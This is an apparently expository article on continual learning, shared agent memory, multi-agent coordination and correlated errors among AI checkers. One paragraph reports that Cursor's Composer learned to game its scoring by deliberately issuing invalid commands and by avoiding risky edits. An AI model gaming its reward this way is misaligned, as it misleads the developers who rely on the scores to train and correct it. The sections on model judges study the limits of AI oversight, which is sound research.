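Developers could in principle train a model on each lesson as it arrives. But apart from the testing problem, they would run into catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new badly damages what a network already knew. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers demonstrated this effect in 1989.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies each of two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, and the model has already learned that (1, 1) should give 2. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3.

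| | First weight | Second weight | Output for (1, 1), should be 2 | Output for (1, 0), should be 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new example alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on both examples | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The model could get both examples right with suitable weights. But the second input in the new example is 0, so training on that example raises the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. The second weight would have to fall to keep the old answer right.

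The last row of the table shows replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Replay requires the developer to keep old data or, as *CLaaS* (2026) notes, to have the model generate substitutes. *DYNA* (2026) describes another approach, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the two-weight model, the old answer depends equally on both weights, so the penalty would produce a compromise that gets both answers wrong. *DYNA* itself stores new facts in a database outside the model, so the model's weights never change and it can't forget anything. Developers can also train small LoRA add-ons, which disturb the original model less.

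### Can a model keep learning?

Continual learning means updating a model's weights from new experience without losing what it knew. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to a model with 4 billion weights. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model questions that weren't in the training material, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

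After the researchers taught every fact by repeating one sentence in two formats, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. After they used 24 varied examples of each fact instead, it correctly answered 46%. With three kinds of distillation, it scored between 13% and 31%.

Oddly, teaching the model new facts through varied examples helped it remember earlier ones. In a second experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught it one fact followed by ten others. When the ten came as varied examples, the model later answered 44 to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly, compared with 8 or 9% when they came as repeated sentences. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference.

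The weights also still held traces of the forgotten facts. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated sentences, but the sentence stating the fact typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability it had gained from training. Log-probability measures how likely the model is to produce the sentence.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried to prevent interference by making successive updates closer to perpendicular. The updates overlapped less, but accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with this method and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to show a benefit. Tang and Yang's finding that facts and skills change the weights in almost perpendicular directions may therefore be less reassuring about interference than it seemed.

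*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces some forgetting to a more mechanical cause, tokens that are missing from the new text. A language model scores each token in its vocabulary using a separate set of output weights. If a developer trains the model further on Korean, many English tokens hardly ever appear, and each training step lowers their scores a little. A widely used training method rescales these small, persistent changes into large ones. A one-line correction removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in all seven stable configurations, with models of up to 12 billion weights. In a Korean test, combining the correction with replay removed 79.8%.

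Methods that prevent forgetting can also preserve knowledge that is out of date. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of teaching one model to use tools, then to answer financial questions, and then to answer biology questions. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, greatly improved the financial answers but lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. Only a method that uses the model's previous version as its teacher finished at or above the starting level in all three subjects. However, distillation methods like this one struggled to replace facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the scores it learned from.

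A model can improve its own weights without gradients. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers, access to its weights and the ability to run itself. The model identified the cause of its errors and edited the weights directly, which raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 percentage points. In another test, its accuracy rose over eight consecutive sessions. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Liu tested self-improvement rather than sharing, but an edit that works in one copy would work in any identical copy.

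### A model retrained every five hours

At least one company, the code editor maker Cursor, has repeatedly updated the weights of its own AI model, Composer, based on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into scores, and adjusts all the model's weights by reinforcement learning. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

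In trials that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles these gains took.

This is the closest thing in use to Hinton's picture of copies that pool their experience, because one customer's session can affect the weights that other customers use later the same day. But it suits habits that show up across many sessions. Jackson and colleagues found the scores so noisy that they needed large batches to make progress, and the bookkeeper's lesson about one bank would be lost when a batch is averaged.

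The method can also spread bad habits. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the scoring to stop both.

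### Notes that many copies can read

A company can have its AI agents share specific lessons in writing. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, which are collections of text files that many agents can read and edit. An agent can connect to up to eight stores, and each store holds up to 10,000 memories. Changes appear in every session that shares the store. The company can restrict some agents to reading, and earlier versions of a file remain available for at least 30 days in case an agent writes something wrong.

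With a shared store, one agent could write "this bank puts the day first", and the agents working for the bookkeeper's colleagues could use the note immediately. The store could also hold a reusable skill, which is a written procedure, perhaps with a program for checking the dates. Sharing a lesson this way takes seconds and changes no weights.

These notes have many of the same limitations as notes between people. They leave out whatever the writer didn't notice, just as early laser builders never thought to mention their short electrical leads. An agent also has to find the right note and process it again in each session. Weight sharing avoids both problems, because the knowledge is already in the model. But people can read, correct or delete a note, models of any design can use it, and thousands of copies can read it at once. Copies of one model have also learned the same meanings for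 words, so they should misunderstand each other less often than people do.

Shared notes also need maintenance, because agents write duplicates and contradict one another. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process in which a model reads a memory store along with up to 100 past sessions and writes a tidier replacement. This integration usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, saw its task completion rate rise about sixfold in its own tests after adopting this process. The announcement gives no starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 90%.

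*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) reports a more informative experiment. Ten agents each answered the same 50 questions in a different order. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. The agents shared examples of successful answers and general rules drawn from their attempts. Their success rate reached 62% after 50 questions each. One agent working alone needed 500 attempts to reach the same rate.

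Sharing therefore made the ten agents ten times faster than one, but they needed just as much experience in total. Copies that average their gradients can also speed up learning at most in proportion to their number. The 500 attempts covered only 50 different questions, so the agents could have benefited from notes on the same question they were answering. The experiment doesn't show how much shared notes would help with new questions.

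In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), enlarging the pool of shared notes didn't reliably improve results, and agents gained most from other users' experience when their own user had no relevant experience. *MemCo* (2026) adds that the value of a shared lesson depends on where the receiving agent is working. For example, the lesson that the day comes first in a date would mislead an agent working with an American bank.

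### Experience that stays private

Many useful lessons contain details that their owners can't or won't share. The bookkeeper's note identifies a client's bank. A law firm's agent might learn how far a certain company will move in negotiations, which the firm must keep confidential and wouldn't want its competitors to know. Businesses also pay for the work that produces such lessons, so they have little reason to use them to improve a model that their rivals use. This limits pooling in the kinds of work where experience is most valuable.

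Removing sensitive details helps protect privacy, but it can also remove what made a lesson useful. Without the bank's name, the bookkeeper's note is just advice to check the date format. *XferAgent* (2026) describes a system in which agents built on different models share general lessons while the original tasks stay with each agent. The system improved results over other memory systems, but it offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

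Federated learning is another way to learn from private data. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). Many phones or organisations each train a copy of a model on their own data, and a central server averages their weight changes. DiLoCo later adapted this procedure to data centres.

Ittai Dayan and colleagues tested the approach in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (2021). Twenty institutions trained a shared model to predict how much oxygen patients would need, without exchanging patient records. Across the sites, it scored an average of 16% higher on a standard measure of accuracy than models trained at a single site.

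The weight changes can still reveal private data. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images and text from gradients alone. Encryption can hide each participant's update so that the server sees only the total. Adding random noise makes individual records harder to recover but usually reduces the model's accuracy. Neither protection determines who owns the finished model or gives competitors a reason to take part. Federated learning also requires every participant to run and train the same model, which rules out the largest models on phones.

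### Learning from a rival's model

A company can keep its model's weights secret, but customers have to see the model's answers, which are enough for distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied deliberately training their R1 model on OpenAI's outputs. They said R1's underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. If so, some knowledge could have passed between the two companies without either intending it.

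Anthropic's *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026) made a larger accusation, that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 tokens each, that would be 16 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of a training set of 10 trillion. A small amount of well-chosen material can still teach a model a lot, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much these companies' models gained.

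Developers can also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, so Composer started with everything that Moonshot's training had stored in those weights.

Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. He used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same company's scores to find the first closed model that reached an open model's score, then counts the months between the two releases. By this method, the gap was close to ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, but later fell to between two and three and a half months.

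The gap differs on other tests. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on benchmarks with unpublished questions. Part of the apparent catching up may therefore come from training that suits the public tests.

Raschka's three-month estimate suggests that a lead on these benchmarks is short-lived, but it doesn't explain how the followers catch up. They might distil the leader's answers, read published research, hire its staff or make the same discoveries independently. An equal score also doesn't mean that the second model has acquired the first one's knowledge, since the two can get different questions right. The estimate leaves out anything companies have built but not released.

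Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull further ahead of open ones by using reinforcement learning directly on users' feedback, as Cursor does. A developer whose model runs mainly on other companies' computers would see much less of that feedback.

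## What does it cost to coordinate many AI agents?

Agents that share notes can each work on their own job. Putting many agents on the same job is harder because what each one does affects the others. Copies of a model in training avoid most of this difficulty, since the software hands out the data and a fixed formula averages the gradients. Agents that each write half of a computer program or a proof can't combine their work by averaging it. In controlled tests, teams of agents have often done no better than a single agent with a similar budget, except on jobs that split into independent parts.

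### Five costs

Suppose a company asks five agents to build an online shop. Someone, usually another agent, first has to divide the job into parts such as the catalogue, the basket and the payment page. If the division is vague, two agents may both write the code that calculates delivery charges. The agent building the payment page can't finish until it knows how the basket stores prices, so it waits or guesses. Two agents may make incompatible changes to the same file, which one of them then has to fix. The agents also all have to read each other's work, and every token an agent reads takes computation and uses up part of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

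Waiting limits what extra agents can achieve, however many there are. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, and n agents can divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If 1% of the job has to happen in sequence, 10,000 agents finish it 99 times faster than one agent would, but if 10% does, only about ten times faster. The formula leaves out the other four costs, so real teams do worse.

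### Brooks's law and fifty million pairs

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, described the same costs in human teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law, which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn about the project from people who would otherwise be working on it, someone has to divide the work again, and there are more people to keep informed. If everyone may need to talk to everyone else, the number of pairs among n people is

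n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Five people form 10 pairs, 50 people form 1,225, and 10,000 agents form 49,995,000. If each agent sent every other agent one message of 100 tokens, each would have to read about a million tokens, enough to fill the context window of many current models.

A hierarchy cuts this traffic. Suppose every ten agents report to a coordinator, every ten coordinators report to a higher one, and so on up to a single coordinator at the top. This takes 1,111 coordinators, and only 11,110 pairs communicate. But detail is lost as coordinators summarize. If each one condenses ten reports to the length of one, the coordinator at the top receives a thousandth of what the 10,000 agents wrote. A discovery that would help an agent in another branch may have to pass through seven coordinators to reach it.

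*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models this trade-off mathematically. Writing and reading a message both use computation, so a message of m tokens uses about 2m tokens of the budget. Longer messages keep more detail but leave less of the budget for the agents doing the work. The coordinator's context window also limits how many reports it can read.

If agents keep a shared record, such as a common folder of notes, each agent writes a finding once and doesn't have to contact the others directly. But reading the whole record would still take a million tokens in this example, so agents have to search it or rely on summaries, and they can miss the entry they need.

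Brooks's remedy was the surgical team, in which a chief programmer does the critical work with support from specialists. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) built an AI version in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, with a coordinator that assigns specialist roles and restricts which agents can communicate with each other. The system produced web applications about as good as those of other agent teams and used a similar number of tokens, but it was slower.

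Wu and colleagues also varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient size. But total tokens kept rising as they added agents, and a customer who wants one application pays for the total. Tokens per agent also don't show whether larger teams built better applications.

### Teams against a single agent

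A team may do better than one agent simply because it uses more computation. To separate this effect from that of teamwork, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same tools and instructions and, on average, the same budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers. The other kinds had a coordinator, open discussion among all the agents, or both.

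| Task | Single agent (% success) | Best kind of team (% success) | How that team was organised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | Coordinator |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 34.7 | Open discussion |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | Open discussion |
| Running commands on a computer | 34.4 | 35.0 | Separate work |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2 | 51.1 | Both |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | Both |

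Averaged over every task and kind of team, the change was −0.3%. Teams did better at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations. They did worse at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only a third agent's work was necessary. Agents that planned without communicating succeeded just 17% of the time.

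Coordination also took many more rounds of reasoning. A single agent needed about 7 rounds per attempt, a team with a coordinator needed 28, and a team with both a coordinator and discussion needed 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts about 69 rounds for six agents and 157 for ten. They concluded that, with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little left for its own reasoning. But the best team size varied in a smaller test with up to nine agents, where one model did best with seven.

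By their count, teams with a coordinator got only about a third as many successes per token as single agents, yet the two had almost the same overall success rate. These results are hard to reconcile with equal token budgets. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the earlier study doesn't describe enforcing a token limit on each attempt. The teams may therefore have used more computation, in which case even the gain in financial analysis is partly a result of that extra computation.

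Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb: a team helps when a single agent would succeed less than about 45% of the time, and does harm when a single agent would succeed more often. Yang and Shi tested this rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They compared one agent with a team of three built from the same model: a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. The team's token limit was four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation.

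The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 percentage points. It lost by 13 and 22 points even in two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45% and the team should have helped. One model resolved 91% of the phone company's cases alone but 11% as a team, which ran out of tokens in two-thirds of its conversations. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in a smaller test, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. They tested only one kind of team, and it had a design fault that may have added to these losses.

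Theory also suggests that a single agent should do well. A message, like a gradient, can't contain information that wasn't in the material used to produce it, so the receiver can't learn more about the right answer from the message than the sender knew. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this argument on questions that require combining several facts, such as when the university attended by a certain novelist's father was founded. They compared one agent with five kinds of team. With 100 tokens for thinking, the teams often did better. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. For example, at 500 tokens it averaged 39.0%, and the best kind of team averaged 38.0%.

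As an exception, Tran and Kiela note that models often make poor use of very long texts, so a team that splits up the reading may catch something a single agent would overlook. Their argument also assumes that one agent could have had all the information, so it doesn't apply when agents gather different information, as the financial analysts did.

All these experiments used models weaker than the best now available, and most of the teams were small. If the 45% rule holds outside customer service, better models will gain less from teamwork on the same tasks. But they can attempt much larger jobs, where a single agent would still usually fail or take too long.

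### How teams go wrong

A team of agents can fail because of a bad plan, a misunderstanding or a weak model, and the final score doesn't show which. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues therefore studied records of 1,642 attempts by seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds: 15.7% came from repeating a completed step, 6.8% from acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking, and only 0.85% from withholding information that another agent needed.

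The agents all wrote in ordinary English, but Cemri and colleagues argue that they were bad at working out what the others needed to know. Redesigning a team while keeping the same model improved its results by up to 15.6%, so organisation explained some of the failures but far from all. The failure rates are out of date, because the systems used models such as GPT-4o. Treating the percentages as the gain from fixing each problem is also risky, because several causes can combine in one failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows for this by giving a single failure more than one label.

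Some of the same problems appeared in a much larger project with a better model. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux, an operating system, for three kinds of processor. Lecture slides from UT Austin add that the work took two weeks, and that the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those compiled by GCC, a standard compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.

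Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by creating a small file that marked the task as taken, and later merged its changes into the shared version. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* reports that these changes often conflicted. According to the UT Austin slides, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 14 read for each one written. Much of that reading would have been code and the agents' own earlier work, which a single agent would also have had to read.

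The worst failure came when the agents moved on to Linux. Until then, each could work on a different failed test. Compiling Linux was one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. For a while, 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini himself had to find a new way to divide the work. He had GCC compile most of the Linux files and the agents' compiler handle a random selection of the rest, so that different agents could look for bugs in different files.

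### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest well-documented case is in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and it was an open question whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, even when the only outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 agents, running at the same time on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into a form a computer could check. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout the search, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 100 agent-years. The total may be lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through.

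OpenAI's staff made the initial division of work by splitting the agents into groups and assigning them different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it. The staff also encouraged the groups to try various approaches. A smaller team had just settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, using nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours, and OpenAI included that result in the instructions for the larger effort.

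Agents could send messages only within their own group. After some time, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received this help. Findings therefore passed between groups as text. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort, but it doesn't say whether that training used anything the agents had discovered, and it mentions no exchange of findings through model weights. It also doesn't disclose the form of messages within a group, how the 10,000 agents divided the work, whether some directed others, or how much work they duplicated.

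The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they seem to have worked for long stretches between messages. If each message went to one agent, at least 94% of the 49,995,000 possible pairs never communicated directly. This resembles the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment, which kept several lines of search going and combined them later.

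Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". In a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Neither total includes the tokens the agents read, for which OpenAI gives no figure.

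No one has published a comparison with a smaller team using the same model, so it is unclear how much of the success came from having 10,000 agents. The effort also depended on people outside the company. OpenAI began it after hearing a rumour that others had solved two famous problems, and later traced the rumour to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Willison reports that they had worked on related questions for almost a year, with extensive help from AI models. Who deserves the credit is disputed. The rumour is another case where a message of a few bits had a large effect.

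A single agent with the same token budget would have been impractical. At about 40 tokens a second, the average speed of these agents, it would have needed a century. It also couldn't have kept 130 billion tokens in its context window, so it would have had to write itself notes and summaries, which lose detail just as messages between agents do. Experiments with equal budgets show that teamwork is often an inefficient use of computation, but a team may still be the only choice for someone who needs an answer this week and can accept the waste.

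### What identical copies save

Copies of one model should be easier to coordinate than the human teams Brooks described, because they have the same training and use words in the same way. If they also have the same instructions, they don't need to bargain over pay or credit, and they have no reason to keep secrets as the rival laser builders did. A new copy is ready to work as soon as its weights have loaded. Software can also start ten copies from the same conversation, each with everything the original had learned about the project. This saves most of the time that Brooks's newcomers took from their colleagues.

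Copies of a model start to have different information as soon as they work on different parts of a job. The three agents in Yang and Shi's customer service team were copies of one model, but only the database agent received the tool definitions. The coordinator had to guess, and sometimes ordered it to use tools that didn't exist. Under a strict count, the database agent carried out only 25% of the orders to change records exactly as issued. In a small trial, showing the coordinator the definitions raised this to 72%, or 13 of 18 orders. Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this correction, so nobody knows how much of the 28-point loss it would have removed.

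Similarity can also make duplicated work worse. Copies given the same material tend to make the same choices, as Carlini's did when they all fixed the same bug, and the same mistakes. OpenAI had to introduce variety by giving its groups different versions of the problem and encouraging different approaches. Human teams already have some of this variety because their members have had different educations and careers.

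The benefit of a shared background is hard to measure. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, teams with a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower when they mixed models than when every member was a copy of the same strong model. But the mixed teams included weaker models, which could explain the difference.

Waiting and conflicting changes come from the job itself, so identical copies face them too. A copy building the payment page still needs to know how another has decided to store prices. Copies also have to read each other's findings, although they could reduce this reading by exchanging internal states instead of text. Kim and colleagues suggest that such exchanges might change how well large teams perform. The receiving agent could skip some of the processing, but it would still have to work out which of the others' findings mattered for its own task.

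## How is shared knowledge checked?

Passing a finding to 10,000 agents helps only if the finding is right. Suppose an agent misreads a statement and writes in the shared notes that an American bank writes the day before the month. Every agent that relies on the note will misdate that bank's transactions, whereas a human bookkeeper who made the same mistake would get one set of accounts wrong. Copying weights spreads mistakes just as effectively, and nobody can find those mistakes by reading the weights.

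One safeguard is to have other copies of the model check a finding before anyone uses it. This is cheap and fast, since 10,000 copies could vote within minutes, but their votes are far weaker evidence than those of 10,000 independent judges.

### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Two copies that process the same text calculate the same probabilities for the next token, apart from rounding. Their answers can still differ, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. But if one copy is prone to a mistaken reading, the others probably are too.

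Survey researchers have a similar problem, since ten people from one street tell them less than ten people from all over the country. Leslie Kish gave a formula for it in *Survey Sampling* (1965). Suppose n judges each score a claim. Each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average score is then

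v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With unrelated errors it would be v ÷ n. The n judges are therefore only as reliable as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation of errors | Effective number for 9 judges | Effective number for 10,000 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of judges can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between judges, however many there are. If r is 0.5, going from 9 judges to 10,000 raises the effective number by 0.2.

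The formula is for averages. For a checker that simply accepts or rejects claims, the danger is that a second checker accepts the same false claim as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If each checker accepts a fraction p of false claims, it simplifies to

both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

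Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of false claims get past both, so the second checker catches 90% of what the first missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and the second checker catches 45% of what the first missed.

### How alike different models' mistakes are

Using models from different companies should lower the correlation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by comparing models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with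 13% for random choice.

Two closely related models from Meta, the nearest in the study to being copies, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

Even independent judges would choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Faulty answer keys may also add to the number of shared mistakes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in the test used for the 71-model comparison contain errors. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake.

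*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Across 130 models, the more capable ones still made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Models that graded others without an answer key also favored models similar to themselves. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, 51% to 41%.

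Differences between models also make sharing more useful. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, the larger ones generally improved more if the two models had been making different mistakes. So if the best models are becoming more alike, they can learn less from one another and are less able to catch one another's errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of similar models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality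 would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of these errors are matters of interpretation, but even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models to judge statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". Up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. They also trained simple detectors to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of detector, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The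 checkers' error rates matter about as much as their similarity, so switching to a more accurate checker may help more than switching to one from another company.

### Learning from unchecked output

Mistakes can also build up over generations of models. A model trained on text that an earlier model wrote picks up the earlier model's errors and adds its own. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, known as model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate an equal amount of text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and so on. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. When later models trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points.

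Rare material disappears first. Suppose 1 in 1,000 medical notes mentions Addison's disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 1,000 new notes. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If none does, a model trained only on those notes will never have encountered the disease, and neither will its successors.

In this version of the experiment, each generation's output replaced the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the real text, performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it. Their later language models did as well as the first generation or better, while models whose data was replaced each generation got steadily worse.

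They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. If the first generation has error e, then after n generations of replacement the error is n × e. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which stays below 1.65 × e however long the process continues. Their image models did less well. Even with accumulated data, the error grew slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

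*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with that paper, finds eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. It argues that the most alarming predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers throw away all their earlier data, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat. Theorists are still working out exactly when collapse occurs. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that repeatedly fitting a bell curve can stay stable even as real data shrinks to a negligible share. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier work showing that keeping old data is not always enough.

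Checking the generated data also makes a large difference. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unchecked answers to a mathematical task did worse than the model that had produced them, even though it had 50 times as much training data. Selecting the examples with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy.

Real checkers make mistakes, and a model can learn those too. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. When an outside checker removed bad images, the final digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the checker, the digits degenerated. But Yi and colleagues also proved, again for a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining moves the model to what the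 checker treats as correct, including the checker's biases. A copy of the model would therefore be a poor checker.

### AI text on the web

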